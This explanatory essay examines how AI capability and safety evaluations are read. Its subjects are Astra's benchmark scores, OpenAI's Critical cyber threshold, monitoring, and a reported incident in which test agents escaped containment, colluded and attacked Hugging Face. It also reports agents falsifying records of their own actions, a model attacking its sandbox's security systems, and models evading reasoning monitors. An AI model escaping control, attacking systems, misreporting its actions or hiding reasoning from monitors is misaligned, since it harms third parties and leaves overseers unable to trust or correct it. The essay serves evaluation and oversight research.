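A reader would conclude from the Standard column alone that Astra's success depends heavily on how much it reasons before acting, but from the other column alone that reasoning effort hardly matters. Astra did better when it didn't have to reconstruct its earlier thinking from notes. Higher spending doesn't explain the higher score, since the 99.9% run cost about $18,800 and the 62.7% run about $26,100.

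ARC Prize uses the Standard set-up to compare models from different companies on equal terms, and the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model does with the tools its developer built for it. Comparing a score from one with a score from the other is misleading. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored in the Standard set-up. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

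Under Harding and Sharadin's definition, the 99.9% is good evidence that Astra can play these games, and the 62.7% shows how much that ability depends on favourable conditions. They treat the software around a network as part of the conditions, but suggest that a network with very elaborate software may count as a new model. Either way, the statement "Astra scored 99.9%" omits the software that helped produce the score.

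In a third set-up, Astra could also write and run its own programs. For a maze-like game with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle combat and predict the guards' patrols, and it checked their predictions against what happened. In other games, it built search algorithms and planners. A learned network had written the kind of explicit search that programmers once had to supply. Whether a system like this plans by search can therefore depend on whether its operator lets it run code.

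ARC Prize doesn't claim that these results show Astra is a general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and nothing in them happens by chance, so even a perfect score is little evidence of how Astra would plan where the rules are uncertain.

### What OpenAI's Critical threshold measures

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is the company's policy for deciding when a model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra was the first model it was placing at the framework's Critical level for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches that level if it meets either of two conditions:

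- It can find previously unknown flaws of every level of severity in many well-defended, critical real-world systems, and develop working ways to exploit them, without human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out new strategies for complete cyberattacks on well-defended targets, given only a general goal.

Both conditions are defined by outcomes, and neither mentions search, world models or objectives, all of which feature in Carlsmith's description of a dangerous system. Although the words "devise" and "strategies" suggest planning, an evaluator could apply the second condition by looking at what the model was told, what it did and whether anyone had done it before. A network that produced such attacks by intuition would meet the condition as fully as one that simulated them first. But a model that can attack an unfamiliar, well-defended target when given a general goal probably does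 plan in some sense, so the threshold may still identify models that plan.

The requirement for new strategies and unknown flaws also rules out a model that only repeats attacks from its training data. When Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of known flaws, OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers. It built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently, and Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Experts also watched Astra find and exploit unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system. Harding and Sharadin would likewise recommend showing Kevin vases he can't have seen.

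OpenAI had begun to act before it had this proof. On 7 August, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) said that the company could not rule out Critical capabilities. Acting on that basis is sensible when failures prove so little, because a company that waited for a clear success would have no extra safeguards in place when it came.

The designation concerns what Astra can do with its full cyber capabilities available, but the version most people use has restrictions. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Harding and Sharadin make a similar distinction between a model's general ability and what it can do in a particular deployment. A perfect filter on the model's outputs would remove its ability in that deployment but leave its general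 ability intact. Anyone who stole the model's weights could run it without the filter, and a refusal rate of 91.5% is also well short of perfect filtering.

OpenAI defines the threshold by a model's results, whatever mechanism produces them, but some of its safeguards look inside the model for early signs of danger. Its monitoring programs read a model's written reasoning as well as its actions, and for GPT-5.6 the company added classifiers that look for signs of cyber abuse in the network's activations.

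### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped its control and attacked Hugging Face, an AI company. OpenAI published its findings in August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. After examining the written reasoning in about 1,300 transcripts, METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

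The agents' reasoning helped explain why they had done harm, though the harm itself was clear without it. The reasoning showed, for example, that agents that began looking for ways to cheat were usually ones whose tasks were accidentally impossible. A developer who knows this can check the tasks as well as strengthen the barriers around the test.

METR warns, however, that the record lacked a small part of the relevant activity, and that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts they examined, the agents had falsified the record of their own actions, though only on a small scale.

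The incident also showed that testing a dangerous system by watching how it behaves can itself lead to harm. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the attack, together with early evidence about Astra, as a reason to strengthen containment and monitoring throughout training.

### What the mechanism adds to a test score

Knowing how a system works can help a tester predict whether more computing time will make it more capable. A strict planner's score is likely to rise with its budget, while a system that only repeats itself will gain little. The tester could discover this difference by raising the budget, but larger budgets will always remain untested. AISI describes an exercise in which models rebuild existing software from scratch, where a recent model used up to a billion tokens to get further than earlier models could. AISI is working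 on ways to forecast such results from smaller runs, and a forecast is more reliable if the tester knows why the score has been rising.

Knowing an agent's mechanism can also help predict how it will perform in situations that no test included. Harding and Sharadin describe how the language model BERT did very well on standard tests of whether one statement follows from another, but relied on three simple rules, such as accepting a conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. Researchers then wrote examples on which these rules gave the wrong answer, and the model's performance fell. They still needed this behavioural test to confirm the weakness, but they knew which test to run because they had a guess about the mechanism. Without such a guess, a tester has to hope that a random sample includes a case that exposes the weakness.

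An ability that a system has but doesn't use is the hardest to detect from behaviour. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI gave its models very difficult or impossible hacking tasks in a simulated environment, where they could attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack those systems in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. Astra is the more capable hacker, so the difference reflects what the models attempted rather than what they could have achieved.

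Good behaviour in 100 independent tests is encouraging, but the model could still misbehave about 3% of the time. A model with that rate has roughly a 5% chance of getting through all 100 tests without an incident. Real use may also present opportunities to misbehave that the tests didn't.

Further training offers a partial check for unused abilities. If a model learns to do something after very little extra training, Harding and Sharadin take that as indirect evidence that the ability was already there. They suggest measuring how hard the ability is to bring out by the amount of computation required. A developer could run this check without understanding the network. Examining the network might show more directly whether an ability is present, but researchers have traced planning in detail only in language models that are much smaller or older than Astra.

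### Reasoning that monitors can't read

The easiest evidence to collect about a large language model's mechanism is the reasoning it writes down. This evidence is imperfect. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, wrongly described how it added numbers. According to Gizmodo, several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called monitoring written reasoning valuable but "fragile".

OpenAI's model card, quoted in The Stack, reports "a substantial decrease" in Astra's monitorability compared with earlier models. Monitorability is how well an observer can tell what a model is doing from its written reasoning. At most output lengths, Astra was significantly harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol.

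Astra's design may be part of the reason. Fortune (2026) describes reports that Astra uses "recurrent depth", in which a network runs its computation through the same layers repeatedly, and that some of its reasoning steps are therefore not in natural language. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, accused the publication that broke the story of causing undue alarm and said there were limits to the company's use of the looped design.

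If Astra used its loops as the Sokoban agent used its extra passes, it could be a strict planner whose plans never appeared in its text. This is the kind of hidden rehearsal that worried Garfinkel, but nobody has shown that Astra does it. ARC Prize also couldn't see the reasoning that Astra carried forward in the Provider Adapter, the set-up that produced the best score.

OpenAI found in tests that models of Astra's class could evade programs that monitor their reasoning. According to its safety overview, these findings come largely from tests in which the model was told to evade the monitor. They show that the ability exists, but not how often Astra would use it unprompted. OpenAI also looked for reasoning hidden inside ordinary-looking text and found no evidence of it, which it takes to suggest that the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. That is a reasonable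 inference, but OpenAI would also have found nothing if the reasoning had been better hidden.

OpenAI is releasing Astra with additional monitoring of its written reasoning, even though that reasoning now reveals less than it used to. The monitors also check the model's actions and can stop a task automatically. If the reasoning shows no sign of an attack, the monitors may still detect one from the model's actions, but only after the model has begun to act.
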